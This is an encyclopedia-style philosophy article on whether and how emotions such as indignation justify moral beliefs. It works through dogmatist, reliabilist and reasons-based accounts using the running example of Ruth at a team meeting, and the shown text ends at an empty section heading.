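# Reliabilist and internalist accounts of how emotions justify moral beliefs

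## What does it mean to say that an emotion justifies a moral belief?

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks how people can know, or reasonably believe, that an act is right or wrong. People often form moral beliefs through emotions. Someone might come to believe through guilt that she treated a friend badly, or through indignation that a judge's sentence was unjust. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to trust such beliefs. As examples of distrust, Harrison (2021), in *Affective Justification*, cites the Stoics, who held that emotions imply false judgements, and a Kantian picture of emotions as too sudden and rash to leave room for reflection. Moral sense theorists such as Francis Hutcheson, in the eighteenth century, were more trusting, and a growing number of contemporary philosophers think that an emotion can give a person good grounds for a belief about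 value. They disagree about where the grounds come from. Reliabilists think the grounds depend on how often beliefs formed from such emotions are true, while internalists think they depend on something within the person's own perspective, such as the felt experience or the reasons behind it.

Suppose Ruth is in a team meeting, and her colleague Daniel asks a question. The manager replies that questions like that are the reason nobody gives Daniel difficult work. A few people laugh. Ruth feels indignation and comes to believe that the remark was wrong.

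### Four questions about Ruth's belief

Ruth's belief is true if the remark was wrong. Wrongness is an evaluative property, which is a property that a moral or other value judgement ascribes to something. Being offensive, admirable or dangerous are other examples. Whether the remark was wrong depends on things like what the manager meant by it and how it affected Daniel, and Ruth could correctly believe that it was wrong without feeling anything. Some philosophers analyse evaluative properties in terms of the emotions that things merit, but even on their analysis, Ruth's indignation does not make the remark wrong, because she may feel an emotion that the remark does not merit.

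Whether the indignation caused the belief is a question for psychology. Ruth may have judged the remark wrong first and become indignant as a result. Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, notes that leading empirical accounts treat emotions as the main drivers of intuitive moral belief, though this view has critics. But wishful thinking also causes beliefs, without justifying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* accordingly treats claims about how emotions explain moral judgement as logically independent of claims about how they justify it.

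Hutton pairs each type of emotion with an evaluative property and calls an emotion fitting if and only if its object has that property. Admiration is fitting when its object is excellent, guilt when the person did something wrong and is to blame for it, and indignation when the deed was wrongful. So Ruth's indignation is fitting exactly when her belief is true. Whether her indignation is fitting is still a separate question from whether her belief is true, since she might have reached the belief by reasoning alone.

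Fittingness also differs from reasonableness. Suppose the manager was quoting a rival's insult to ridicule the rival, and Ruth walked in mid-sentence. The manager did nothing wrong, so Ruth's indignation does not fit, but it was a sensible response to what she heard. Fritz (2022), in *Encroachment on Emotion*, identifies a separate standard for emotions that philosophers variously call "subjective fittingness", "warrant" or "epistemic justification". The term "epistemic justification" can be confusing here, because it concerns whether the emotion is justified, while this section is about whether the emotion justifies a belief.

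The justification at issue is epistemic, which means roughly that good reasons or evidence support the belief. Harrison contrasts it with moral and prudential justification. A patient may do well to believe that her illness will pass, because hope helps her, even if she has no evidence that it will. Loyalty to Daniel might likewise give Ruth a moral reason to take his side without giving her any evidence that the manager acted wrongly. A justified belief can be false, as it plausibly is in the case of the half-heard quotation. Hutton's discussion of moods suggests a more troublesome case. Someone who is having a bad day may become indignant at an innocuous remark. Imagine that Ruth is in such a mood and would have bristled at anything the manager said, but that the remark happened to be morally wrong. Then her belief is true, her indignation caused it, and her indignation is fitting, but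 philosophers will disagree about whether the belief is justified.

### The justificatory thesis

The justificatory thesis is the claim that emotional experience can give immediate, defeasible justification to a belief about value. An emotional experience here is a felt episode directed at something, such as Ruth's indignation at the manager's remark, so the thesis does not cover moods or lasting sentiments. In *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, Cowan defends a closely related claim and calls emotions *a* source of immediate justification, which leaves room for others. The thesis concerns beliefs about the world. Ruth's indignation obviously gives her grounds for believing that she is indignant, and Carter points out in *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem* that even opponents of the thesis might grant emotions that role. They dispute whether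 her indignation gives her grounds for believing something about the remark.

Justification is "immediate" if it does not depend on the justification of any other belief. In Harrison's example, if you see a small insect on your shoulder, your visual experience justifies your belief that it is there, and you need no further justified belief about how well your eyes work. If a friend tells you that the insect is on your back, where you cannot see it, your justification depends on your being justified in believing, for example, that your friend is honest and can see properly. In the meeting example, the thesis implies that Ruth's indignation can support her belief even if she has no justified view on whether public belittlement is wrong in general or whether her indignation is a good guide. If she had missed the meeting and heard from someone else that the manager had behaved badly, her justification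 would have been mediate.

Even an emotion that is said to justify a belief immediately, in this sense, depends on other mental states. Ruth has to hear and understand the remark before she can be indignant at it. Philosophers call the perception, memory, belief or imagining to which an emotion responds its cognitive base, and some argue that dependence on a base rules out immediate justification.

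"Prima facie" justification holds unless something defeats it. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification. If Ruth realises that she has slept only three hours and has been snapping at everyone since breakfast, she has reason to stop trusting her indignation, although she has learned nothing new about the remark. If Daniel tells her afterwards that he and the manager trade insults of this kind for fun and that he enjoyed it, she has evidence that the remark was not wrong after all. A defeater can also be false information. In Carter's example, a woman admires a stranger, and a liar then tells her that she has swallowed a drug that randomly manipulates her affective responses. On standard views of defeat, believing the liar removes the justification that her admiration had given her until then, even though there was no drug.

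Most defenders of the view that emotions justify moral beliefs claim only that the justification is prima facie, since emotions, like eyesight, are sometimes mistaken. Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, leaves open a stronger view, modelled on John McDowell's account of perception, on which an emotion that really reveals a value gives a conclusive reason for the belief.

Suppose that Ruth feels the indignation, but her belief that the remark was wrong rests only on her long-standing dislike of the manager, of whom she always believes the worst. If the justificatory thesis is right, her indignation still gives her justification for believing that the remark was wrong. Epistemologists say that she has propositional justification but lacks doxastic justification, which requires her to base the belief on what supports it. Basing a belief on an emotion may well involve the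 emotion's causing it, so the question about causes is relevant here too. Harrison is mainly concerned with propositional justification. Cowan's version of the thesis covers both kinds: emotions give people justification for evaluative beliefs, and people sometimes hold justified beliefs on that basis.

### Perceiving value and justifying belief

Much of the support for the justificatory thesis comes from philosophers who compare emotions with sense perception. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, develops a theory on which emotions represent the world as being a certain way, much as sensory experiences do. Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, illustrates the idea with a passage from Sabine Döring, in which the harsh punishment of a toddler seems unjust to someone who is indignant at it, just as a cat seems to be on a mat to someone looking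 at it. The comparison helps to explain why a person can fear a house spider that she firmly believes is harmless. If her fear were a judgement that the spider is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself. Her fear seems closer to a visual illusion, which persists after she has learned the truth.

Carter distinguishes two claims that the comparison of emotion with perception tends to conflate. The first is that emotions are perceptual experiences of evaluative properties. The second is that emotions give immediate prima facie justification to beliefs about value, as sense perception does to beliefs about the physical world. The labels have not made this distinction clearer. Cowan called the second claim "Epistemic Perceptualism" in *Epistemic perceptualism and neo-sentimentalist objections* (2015), but later renamed it "Epistemic Sentimentalism" because he thought that name more informative.

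The claim that Ruth's indignation is a perception of wrongness does not entail that it justifies her belief. That conclusion needs the further premise that perceptions of this sort justify beliefs, which a theory of what emotions are does not supply. Carter asks us to suppose that emotions resembled perceptions in many respects but were no more reliable than guesses. They would then hardly justify anything. A critic might also accept that emotions are perceptions but point to a difference that matters for justification. Mitchell reports an example from Michael Brady, who argues that it always makes sense to ask someone for her reasons for being afraid of a dog, whereas it is normally odd to ask "why do you see that as a tree?" Whether this difference prevents emotions from justifying beliefs is disputed, but there would be nothing to dispute if an emotion's being a perception already entailed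 that it justifies beliefs.

The justificatory thesis does not entail the perceptual theory either. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni hold that emotions are evaluative attitudes. On their account, to believe something is to take it as true without also representing that it is true, and similarly, to be angry at a remark is to take it as offensive. The emotion need not have offensiveness as part of its content, as a perception of offensiveness would. Mitchell observes that their theory nonetheless keeps a positive role for emotions in justifying beliefs.

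### The regress problem

The thesis matters to moral epistemology mainly because of the old regress problem about justification. Ruth may say that the remark was wrong because it humiliated Daniel for no purpose. That reason supports her belief only if she is justified in thinking that pointless humiliation is wrong. She may defend that second belief by citing a principle about respect, but the principle needs justification too. The chain of moral beliefs either goes on forever, loops back on itself, or ends in a belief whose justification does not come from other beliefs.

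Few philosophers accept an endless chain, and one common objection is that human minds are finite. Coherentists accept something like the loop, holding that beliefs are justified by belonging to a set whose members support one another. Carter argues that this fits beliefs about value badly. In Carter's example, you hear a noise from a drawer, open it, and find a cobra. Your belief that the thing in the drawer is fearsome is justified only once the drawer is open, yet Carter claims that it coheres with your other beliefs equally well before and after. This argument overlooks the new belief you gain by opening the drawer, that there is a cobra inside, which a coherentist can appeal to. Another of Carter's points is harder to answer. If only beliefs can justify beliefs, then no emotion could ever lend any support to a belief about value, and even many critics of the justificatory thesis do not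 want to go that far.

Foundationalists hold that the chain of justification ends in beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. An older version, which Carter traces to Descartes, required the support for such a belief to make it certain, and indignation cannot do that. Modest foundationalism requires only adequate support, which can be fallible. Emotions can meet this requirement and end the chain only if they give at least prima facie justification, which is roughly the justificatory thesis.

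This is why the perceptual comparison appeals to philosophers such as Tappolet and Döring. People ordinarily stop asking for reasons when someone says she saw the thing for herself. If Ruth's indignation works in the same way, her belief about the remark can rest directly on the experience. Döring argues that an emotion can justify a belief because it represents the world as a sense perception does, and Tappolet links the resulting view to foundationalism. Cowan describes the attraction as a source of justification "that is not itself in need of justification". The comparison also offers an alternative to rational intuitionism, which says that people simply grasp certain moral truths as self-evident. Critics find the faculty that this requires mysterious, whereas indignation and guilt are familiar parts of human psychology.

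Tappolet thinks the hope is easy to satisfy because prima facie justification is quite a minimal status. Carter objects that even a minimal status can be hard to earn, and that the foundations would be weak if an emotion could confer it under almost any conditions. A second worry is that emotions themselves seem open to demands for justification, so the regress might continue through them. *Emotion-enriched moral perception* develops a partial answer from the hypothesis that emotions can shape perceptual experience so that people perceive moral properties. Such experiences would justify moral beliefs only if the underlying emotions were justified, but a justified emotion would require only some non-moral information and a fitting response to it. On this account, Ruth must have heard what the manager said, but she needs no prior justified moral belief. The regress of *moral* justification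 could therefore end with her response, even though her indignation depends on non-moral information.

### Internalism and externalism

Explanations of how an emotion can justify a moral belief follow the general division in epistemology between internalism and externalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* defines internalism as the view that justification depends wholly on internal conditions, so if two thinkers are internally identical, the same beliefs are justified for both.

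Internalists disagree about what counts as internal. Accessibilists count whatever the thinker can discover by reflection or introspection. Mentalists, to use Feldman and Conee's term from *Internalism Defended*, count whatever is in the thinker's mind. If Ruth has an old resentment of the manager that no amount of reflection would reveal to her, a mentalist can let it bear on her justification because it is in her mind, but an accessibilist cannot.

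Externalism is the denial of internalism. Externalists can agree that Ruth's perspective matters, but they hold that something outside it can matter too. Imagine a second Ruth, exactly like the first in her thoughts, memories and feelings, who has just joined an office where remarks of this kind are nearly always affectionate teasing that everyone involved enjoys. Internalists have to say that the two women's beliefs are equally justified, but externalists can disagree.

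Internalists hold that whether Ruth's indignation at the original meeting justifies her belief depends only on what lies within her own perspective. This could be how the indignation feels, as emotional dogmatism holds, or what reasons she has for it. Externalists hold that the justification can depend on facts she may not know. According to emotional reliabilism, it depends on whether beliefs formed from indignation like hers are mostly true.

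## Can the feeling alone justify the belief?

Emotional dogmatism is the view that an emotional experience justifies a belief about value because of its phenomenal character, which is what it is like to have the experience. If the view is true, the way Ruth's indignation feels gives her justification for believing that the manager's remark was wrong, whether or not indignation like hers is a good guide to what is wrong. "Dogmatism" here is a neutral term for believing something on the basis of a mental state that neither has nor needs a justification of its own.

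The view is modelled on a theory of sense perception, which Kriegel introduces in *The Limits of Experience* with a case he calls Dark Room. You wake from a nap in a pitch-dark, unfamiliar room, and a voice asks whether you believe there is a laptop in the room, disbelieve it, or suspend judgement. You should suspend judgement, because you have nothing to base a belief on. Then the lights come on and you see a laptop in front of you. When the voice asks again, you should believe there is a laptop in the room, and it would be strangely overcautious to keep suspending judgement.

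The visual experience appears to justify the belief and to need no justification itself. James Pryor, a leading dogmatist about perception, points out that it would be odd to ask what gives you the right to have that experience. To stop the regress of justification, a foundationalist needs a state that can justify a belief without needing to be justified.

Other experiences do not have this power. If you lie in the dark and imagine a laptop, nobody will ask you to justify imagining it, but it gives you no reason to believe that a laptop is there. Pryor explains the difference by the "phenomenal force" of perceptual experience. When you see the laptop, it "feels as if" you can tell that it is there. Michael Huemer turns a similar idea into a general principle, phenomenal conservatism: if something seems to a person to be so, she thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing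 it.

A seeming, in this sense, is not a belief, since an illusion can persist after we stop believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* adds that a seeming is not an inclination to believe either. Someone may be inclined to believe in life after death only because they want it to exist, even though it doesn't seem to them that it does.

### Extending the principle to emotion

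Huemer applies his principle to perception, memory and intellectual intuition. To add emotions to the list, a dogmatist has to show that emotions make things appear a certain way. Kriegel, who ends up rejecting dogmatism, thinks there is a reasonable case for this. Emotions plausibly evolved as a quick and rough way of tracking what is good or bad in the environment, much as perception evolved to track its other features. People also undergo emotions passively. Ruth can leave the meeting or concentrate on her notes, but she cannot simply decide to stop being indignant, just as she cannot decide not to see the table when her eyes are open. She also normally takes her indignation at face value, as you take the look of the laptop, rather than reasoning that she is indignant and therefore the remark was probably wrong.

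The point about passivity is weak on its own, since headaches are also passive but do not make anything outside the body seem a certain way. The last point is better evidence because it concerns how people get from the experience to the belief.

If emotions deliver appearances, the argument for the justificatory thesis is short. States in which something appears to be so can immediately justify the belief that it is so. In indignation, an act appears wrong, so indignation can immediately justify the belief that the act is wrong. Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, attributes much of the thesis's appeal to how little this justification requires, since that leaves a sceptic with less to attack.

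Emotional dogmatism goes further than that argument's conclusion by adding that the emotion justifies the belief because of how it feels. A reliabilist could agree that Ruth's indignation immediately justifies her belief, but say that it does so because such indignation is usually right. Dogmatists resist this partly because of the new evil demon case, in which a thoroughly deceived thinker has the same experiences as an ordinary person and seems no less justified.

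### Wishful and biased feelings

The best-known objection to dogmatism is that it counts too many beliefs as justified. Peter Markie imagines two people panning for gold who see the same nugget. One is an expert who has learned to recognise gold on sight. The other is a novice who wants gold so badly that the nugget seems to him to be gold. Huemer's principle gives both of them prima facie justification for believing it is gold. Markie thinks that wishful thinking cannot give the novice the justification that the expert has from training.

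Harrison adapts an example of Brady's to make the same objection to emotional dogmatism. An interviewer feels suspicious of a job candidate, who seems duplicitous to her. In one version, the suspicion is a response to real signs of duplicity, such as a habit of avoiding the panel's gaze. In another, the candidate is a woman, and the suspicion comes from a bias against women that the interviewer does not know she has. Because the candidate seems duplicitous in both versions, emotional dogmatism implies that the suspicion gives the interviewer prima facie justification in both.

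A dogmatist can accept this and reply that the justification is only prima facie and easily defeated, and that our intuitions may be too coarse to distinguish a fragile justification from none. Harrison argues that this reply makes it too easy to gain justification by forgetting. She describes a woman who lives among racists and, wanting to fit in, immerses herself in their propaganda until people from a certain ethnic group habitually seem to her to be acting suspiciously. As long as she remembers how she came to see them this way, she has a defeater. Years later, she has forgotten this discreditable fact about herself and so no longer has the defeater. Dogmatism implies that her suspicions now justify her beliefs, although nothing else has changed.

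Perhaps the woman's moral failings or careless inquiry distort our reaction to the case, so Harrison offers a more innocent one. A man who longs to be liked comes to think that anyone who remembers his name must be very fond of him, and he feels joy whenever he hears it. He has done nothing wrong and is not conducting an inquiry, but it still seems odd that his joy should start to justify his belief that something good has happened to him once he forgets the wishful thinking behind it. Huemer once proposed that a belief is justified only if the person had adequate justification when she first adopted it. That would handle old beliefs stored in memory, but in Harrison's cases each new encounter produces a new feeling and a new belief.

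These cases do not refute internalism as such. Mentalists can say that the interviewer's bias spoils her justification even though she cannot detect it, because the bias is in her mind. Emotional dogmatists hold that the feel of the suspicion is enough, so they must either accept that the biased interviewer's belief is justified or require something more of the experience.

### Seeming to be aware of what makes the belief true

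Elijah Chudnoff has proposed a stricter version of dogmatism about perception, in which an experience immediately justifies a belief only if the experience has "presentational phenomenology". It must make the content of the belief seem true, and it must also seem to make the person aware of a truthmaker for the belief, the part of the world that makes it true.

Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016), in *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, illustrate the condition with a wailing siren. When you hear it, what makes your belief true seems to be there before you. By contrast, a parking attendant may see a car next to a fire hydrant as illegally parked, but part of what makes it illegally parked is that certain laws exist, and he does not seem to see those. Similarly, an antique dealer may see a desk as eighteenth-century French without seeming to see anybody making it. Their experiences justify these beliefs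 only with the help of what they know about parking law and antiques.

Harrison notes that the condition handles the case of the novice prospector, since the pebble's chemical composition is not something he seems to see. For the same reason, the expert's eyesight does not immediately justify her belief either; she also needs her knowledge of gold.

Brogaard and Chudnoff argue that emotions never meet the condition. On their view, an emotion is an experience of one's body or mind responding to something, and the response attributes a value to that thing. When Ruth tenses up at the remark, she is aware of the remark through hearing and of the tension through bodily sensation. Her indignation attributes wrongness to the remark, but it does not make her aware of anything new. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe about a child who is terrified of a scrap of red satin because he thinks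 his nurse has told him it is a bit of Satan. His fear does not make him aware of anything beyond the scrap he already sees.

Could Ruth's indignation make her aware of the wrongness itself? Brogaard and Chudnoff consider the parallel question about fear of a snake. A snake is fearsome if it merits fear, and it can cause fear without meriting it. Whether it merits fear depends on what it can do, which nobody can see just by looking. Ruth seems to be in at least as bad a position. Whether the remark merits indignation depends partly on what the manager meant and on how he and Daniel usually talk to each other, and she does not hear those things in the remark.

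This argument may rule out too much. Whether the object in Dark Room is a laptop or an empty casing depends on what is inside it, and you cannot see that either. If hidden conditions disqualify an experience, sight does not immediately justify even the belief that the object is a laptop, which is the kind of belief that made dogmatism attractive. Chudnoff could accept this and say that sight immediately justifies only beliefs about such things as shape and colour, but many dogmatists would be reluctant to accept that restriction.

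The condition also requires only that the experience *seem* to make the person aware of a truthmaker, so a hallucinated siren can meet it. An account of what fearsomeness consists in therefore does not settle whether fear meets the condition, which depends on how the snake appears to someone who is afraid of it. Brogaard and Chudnoff say that emotions do not even seem to introduce new objects of awareness. Harrison doubts that many people share their intuitions, and she mentions philosophers, including Mitchell, who think that an emotion can feel merited by its object. In her later thesis, she says outright that the objection fails, because evaluative properties can be direct or indirect objects of emotional awareness. Introspection is unlikely to settle this disagreement, so the argument is inconclusive.

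Brogaard and Chudnoff's second argument starts from the fact that perception can resist evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal after you have measured them. Perhaps experiences can justify beliefs immediately because they resist evidence in this way. Some emotions resist evidence too. Brogaard and Chudnoff's friend Ethan is terrified on every flight, although he knows that flying is safer than riding a tractor. But they think his fear persists because he is irrational, whereas nobody is irrational for seeing the lines as unequal. When people are more rational, their emotions tend to change with the evidence.

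The difference is real, but it counts against emotional dogmatism only if an experience must resist evidence to justify a belief, and it is hard to see why it must. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we learn that they are equal, so the resistance preserves a false appearance. Ruth's indignation might fade if she learned that Daniel had enjoyed the joke, but that hardly makes it worse support for her belief before she learns this.

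Harrison also objects to the strict version, but on the grounds that it is unclear what makes a value belief true. Suppose the belief is that the candidate is duplicitous. If its truthmaker is the evaluative property, her duplicity, then the new condition adds nothing, because a suspicion that makes her seem duplicitous to the biased interviewer presumably also makes him seem to be aware of her duplicity. If the truthmaker is instead the set of ordinary features that would make someone duplicitous, such as saying one thing to the panel and another to the receptionist, Harrison thinks the condition excludes the biased interviewer, who is reacting to the candidate's being a woman, but also excludes too many respectable emotions. People who feel awe at a painting rarely seem to be aware of everything that makes it beautiful. If the dogmatist relaxes the condition to require only that people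 can gesture at the relevant features, the biased interviewer can meet it too, by saying that "there's just something about" the candidate.

The first half of this dilemma is convincing. The second half relies on Harrison's assumption that an account of how emotions justify should cover a broad range of value beliefs. The justificatory thesis is only that emotions *can* justify such beliefs, so a dogmatist might be content with the cases in which the relevant features are plain. Ruth's may be one of them, since she can say quite a lot about what was wrong with the remark. But two problems remain. Bias can make an ordinary pause look like an evasion, so the biased interviewer may well seem to notice exactly the features that would make the candidate duplicitous. And Ruth's apparent awareness of the features that made the remark wrong comes from her hearing and understanding, so it is unclear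 what the feel of her indignation adds.

Harrison also considers two restrictions modelled on other replies to the gold case. Matthew McGrath suggests that a seeming immediately justifies a belief only if it does not arise from another seeming by something like an inference. The novice's mind jumps from "yellowish pebble" to "gold", so his seeming does not qualify. But every emotion responds to a cognitive base. Even a perceptive interviewer's suspicion arises from what she sees and hears, so McGrath's restriction may leave emotions able to pass on justification but unable to supply it immediately. Markie himself requires the seeming to come from knowing how to recognise the property in question. This rules out the biased interviewer's suspicion, but on his account the know-how depends on background evidence about what things with that property are like. The justification is then doubtfully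 immediate, and the background evidence, rather than the feeling, appears to justify the belief. Harrison calls the prospects of emotional dogmatism "bleak", but her conclusion is inductive, based on the versions she has examined, and she allows that somebody might devise a better one.

### Carter's dilemma

Carter presents the general problem as a dilemma for Huemer's principle. If the principle is liberal enough to cover emotional seemings, it also covers the wishful prospector's seeming. If a dogmatist restricts the principle to exclude that seeming, it becomes harder to argue that emotions still qualify.

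The second option is less clearly hopeless than the first. Carter shows that someone who adopts a strict principle needs a further argument about emotions, but doesn't show that every such argument would fail. The failures Harrison describes are a reason to be pessimistic about the second option.

Tappolet, who regards prima facie justification as a minimal status, would probably prefer the liberal option. She thinks that being afraid of a dog surely gives someone a little justification for believing that the dog is fearsome. On this view, the biased interviewer may also have a little justification, which evidence of her bias would remove. But the interviewer has no such evidence, so nothing defeats her justification. Unless Tappolet adds that fear and suspicion supply very little justification, the interviewer may end up entitled to her belief.

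Huemer defends the liberal principle more ambitiously, arguing that every belief with a serious claim to be justified rests ultimately on how things seem, including the belief that seemings do not justify anything. Anyone who denies that seemings justify therefore undermines her own position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Laurence BonJour's reply that only *some* seemings need to justify beliefs. A philosopher can trust perception, memory and intuition but distrust indignation without undermining her own position, so even if Huemer's argument works, it does not show that emotions justify beliefs.

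### A justified belief in reliability

Kriegel thinks that dogmatists have misread Dark Room. In his view, the case shows that you should believe the laptop is there once you have seen it, but not that the experience alone justifies this belief. All your life you have acted on what you see, reaching for laptops where they appeared to be and finding them there. This could hardly have kept working if your eyes had misled you, so you have a justified standing belief, which you seldom notice, that trusting your eyes leads to true beliefs. Kriegel proposes that your experience justifies your belief about the laptop only together with this standing belief. Perceptual justification would then not be immediate, because it would depend on the justification of another belief.

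Kriegel's main argument is that epistemic justification, unlike practical justification, has to be connected with truth. Dogmatists say that experiences justify beliefs because of how the experiences feel, regardless of any connection with truth. Kriegel thinks the feeling Pryor describes, of being able to tell that something is so, does not help because it is still only a feeling.

Kriegel compares experiences to anonymous letters. Every few days Jimmy receives a letter stating some fact he knows nothing about, such as that there are 73 species of beetle in Tasmania. Jimmy believes them all. He is not justified, even if he believes them only tentatively, until he has some reason to think such letters tend to be accurate. A dogmatist will answer that reading a sentence about beetles does not make it seem to Jimmy that there are 73 species, whereas seeing a laptop makes it seem that a laptop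 is there. Kriegel accepts this difference, so he looks for a case in which people have appearances but lack a well-justified belief that those appearances are reliable. He thinks moral emotions provide one.

If you suddenly felt suspicious of someone in a version of Dark Room, it would be much less obvious that you were justified in believing he is dishonest. Sensible people believe their eyes almost automatically but have learned to be more careful with their anger and guilt. Kriegel's explanation is that acting on unexamined emotions has turned out badly for most of us far more often than acting on unexamined perceptions. The belief that emotions are reliable is therefore much less justified than the belief that perception is, which makes it less plausible that an emotion justifies a moral belief by its feel alone.

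Kriegel's argument leaves room for emotions to support moral beliefs. He grants that an act can appear unjust to someone who is indignant at it, and he treats the difference between emotion and perception as one of degree. On his account, Ruth's indignation could help justify her belief if she has good reason to think that indignation like hers is reliable. But it could not do so immediately, so her belief could not end the regress as defenders of the justificatory thesis hope.

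Kriegel's conclusion at the end of the paper is mainly about perception. He now thinks that its phenomenal character alone does not justify beliefs either. He admits that this leaves him unable to explain where justification first comes from, since the belief in reliability needs justification too. He answers, and argues elsewhere, that foundational beliefs rest on acquaintance with the facts that make them true. Acquaintance is a direct awareness that, unlike a seeming, cannot occur unless its object exists. Kriegel applies this idea to empirical knowledge and does not say whether anybody is acquainted with the wrongness of an act.

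Kriegel's test of reliability, which judges our emotions by whether acting on them brings desirable outcomes, also fits moral beliefs poorly. The test makes sense for laptops, because if you reach for one and find it, your belief about where it was is very likely true. But suppose Ruth objects to the remark and the manager passes her over for promotion. The outcome is bad for her, but her belief may still be true. She could check her indignation against her calmer moral judgements, but then she would be relying on further moral beliefs whose justification is also in question. This makes it harder than Kriegel suggests to justify the belief that moral emotions are reliable, and it also weakens his evidence that they are unreliable.

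Dogmatists can explain our caution about emotions without giving up their view. Everyone has learned that anger can mislead, and this partially defeats the justification that anger provides. Hardly anyone has a similar defeater for ordinary eyesight. Kriegel responds with the case of Mona, who knows that spheres look like cubes to her and cubes look like spheres. When something looks like a cube to her, a dogmatist presumably has to say that she has prima facie justification for believing that it is a cube, and that what she knows about her eyes immediately defeats that justification. Kriegel finds this odd, because nothing connects her experience with the truth of that belief. But a dogmatist who denies that justification requires such a connection has little reason to agree.

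Another response is that an experience justifies a belief as long as there is no reason to doubt the experience. Kriegel asks whether the person must be aware that there is no such reason. If she must, her justification again depends on another justified belief. If not, he thinks the connection with truth is still missing. Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, argues that the demand for this further justification is either easy to meet or unfair. Kriegel's demand might seem unfair, since he requires a justified belief to back perception but not acquaintance. He can reply that acquaintance has its own connection with truth, because nobody can be acquainted with something that is not there.

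The two sides disagree most sharply about people who have no track record to consult. Suppose a small child sees other children mocking a boy's stammer and feels indignant for the first time. She has no beliefs about whether indignation is reliable, and no reason to distrust it. Emotional dogmatism implies that she has some justification for believing that the mockery is wrong. Kriegel's view implies that her indignation does not yet give her any. He suggests in a note that it may not be counterintuitive to deny justification to infants and simple animals who lack beliefs about reliability. Many people will want to say that the child is justified, but if asked why, they might well mention what she saw the other children do before they mentioned how it made her feel.

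## Must an emotion have good reasons behind it before it can justify?

We can reasonably ask the indignant child why she is upset, and she can answer that the others were making fun of the way the boy talks. If her only answer were that she dislikes those children, we would think less of her indignation. Someone might ask what causes her to see the playground fence, but nobody would ask her to justify seeing it.

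*From Justified Emotions to Justified Evaluative Judgements* (Deonna and Teroni 2012) points out that the difference carries over to beliefs. "I can see one" is a good answer when someone asks why you think there is a station wagon in the street, but "I'm angry at it" is an odd defence of the belief that a remark was offensive, and it invites the question of why you are angry. Deonna and Teroni conclude that emotions, unlike perceptions, are states for which people have or lack reasons.

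This makes the reasons view attractive. On this view, an emotion can support a moral belief only through the reasons that justify the emotion itself. Ruth's indignation supports her belief about the manager's remark if what she heard gave her good reason to be indignant. Otherwise it gives the belief no support, however strongly she feels it. The view is plausible in Cowan's example of someone who feels guilty about lying to a partner but has no justification for believing that the lie happened. The guilt is defective too, and can hardly show that the person did wrong.

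### Brady's two arguments

Brady argues that emotions are never conclusive reasons for beliefs about value, because an emotion always leaves open the question "why?". Your fear of a dog, for example, cannot settle whether the dog is dangerous.

Mitchell replies that the question is sometimes out of place. It would be strange to ask a woman crying at her mother's funeral why she is sad about the death. An acquaintance who meets her later that day might ask why she is sad, but only to find out what happened, and he would not then ask her to justify her grief. This is a weak counterexample. The question is out of place because everyone already knows that she has lost her mother, which is a reason for her grief. Mitchell says that her grief itself expresses what the loss means to her, but we would still think it unjustified if her mother turned out to be alive and she had no good reason to think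 otherwise.

Mitchell also explains why we question emotions more often than perceptions. Fear presents a dog as dangerous *to me*, so I can be wrong about the dog or about its relation to me. Every emotion also adds a feeling of approval or disapproval, which can be mistaken too. Because emotions can be mistaken in more ways, we will question them more, even if some are conclusive reasons. This is a better reply, but defenders of the justificatory thesis hardly need it, since Brady's argument does not threaten prima facie justification.

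His other argument does. It relies on an analysis of evaluative concepts in which judging a dog dangerous means, at least in part, judging that fear of it is appropriate. If your fear were a reason to judge the dog dangerous, it would also be a reason to judge that your fear is appropriate. Brady finds it implausible that fear could justify itself in this way, even provisionally. Similarly, if wrong acts are those that merit indignation, Ruth would be citing her indignation as evidence that it is merited.

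Deonna and Teroni answer that even if judging a tomato red is judging that it would be correct to see it as red, seeing it as red can still justify the judgement. Brady's argument also seems to confuse fittingness with reasonableness, which differed when Ruth walked in on the half-heard quotation. If her indignation supports the belief that the remark was wrong, it also supports the belief that her indignation is fitting. It does not follow that her indignation makes itself reasonable, because its reasonableness depends on what she heard. Cowan likewise denies that whatever can justify other states must be able to justify itself, and compares emotions to judges, who can sentence other people but not themselves.

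Mitchell replies that Brady has misdescribed the reason. The fact that you are afraid may be poor evidence of danger on its own, but in being afraid you experience the dog as dangerous, and you experience the danger as there whether or not you are afraid. Your fear may also feel merited by the danger. Mitchell contrasts this with a person with a phobia who experiences his revulsion as merely triggered by spiders. Feeling that an emotion is merited is different from judging that it is, so the emotion need not include a judgement about its own merit. This answers the charge of self-justification, but it makes justification depend on how the emotion feels again. The biased interviewer's suspicion of the candidate presumably feels merited too, so Mitchell's reply faces the main difficulty for emotional dogmatism.

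### Emotions and attention

Brady gives emotions a smaller role. Echeverri's *Emotional Justification* discusses an example of Brady's in which you hear a noise downstairs while trying to get to sleep. Your fear makes you listen for other noises and try to think of harmless explanations. On Brady's account, what you find this way, rather than the fear itself, bears on whether you are in danger, and you recognise the danger through a non-emotional ability. Ruth's indignation might similarly make her watch Daniel's face and recall how the manager spoke to him last week. At most, her indignation would justify her belief by proxy, until she found the reasons that really support it.

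Cowan reports that Brady also takes the main aim of thinking about value to be understanding it, rather than having justified beliefs about it. That would help to explain why "because I feel guilty" is a disappointing defence of a moral belief. The guilt may be a good sign that you did something wrong, but mentioning it does not show that you understand why it was wrong.

Echeverri objects that emotions do not always prompt a search for reasons. Someone who runs away from a dog has no time to search, but his fear seems to have made him aware of the danger. Echeverri also argues that emotions could not direct attention to what is significant in a situation unless they were already sensitive to it, which comes close to saying that they give us access to value. But sensitivity may not be enough for justification. A guard dog is sensitive to strangers and draws its owner's attention to them.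 Before she has looked, its barking plausibly justifies her in believing that someone is at the gate only if she knows what it barks at or, as a reliabilist would say, only if it is usually right.

### How a cognitive base justifies an emotion

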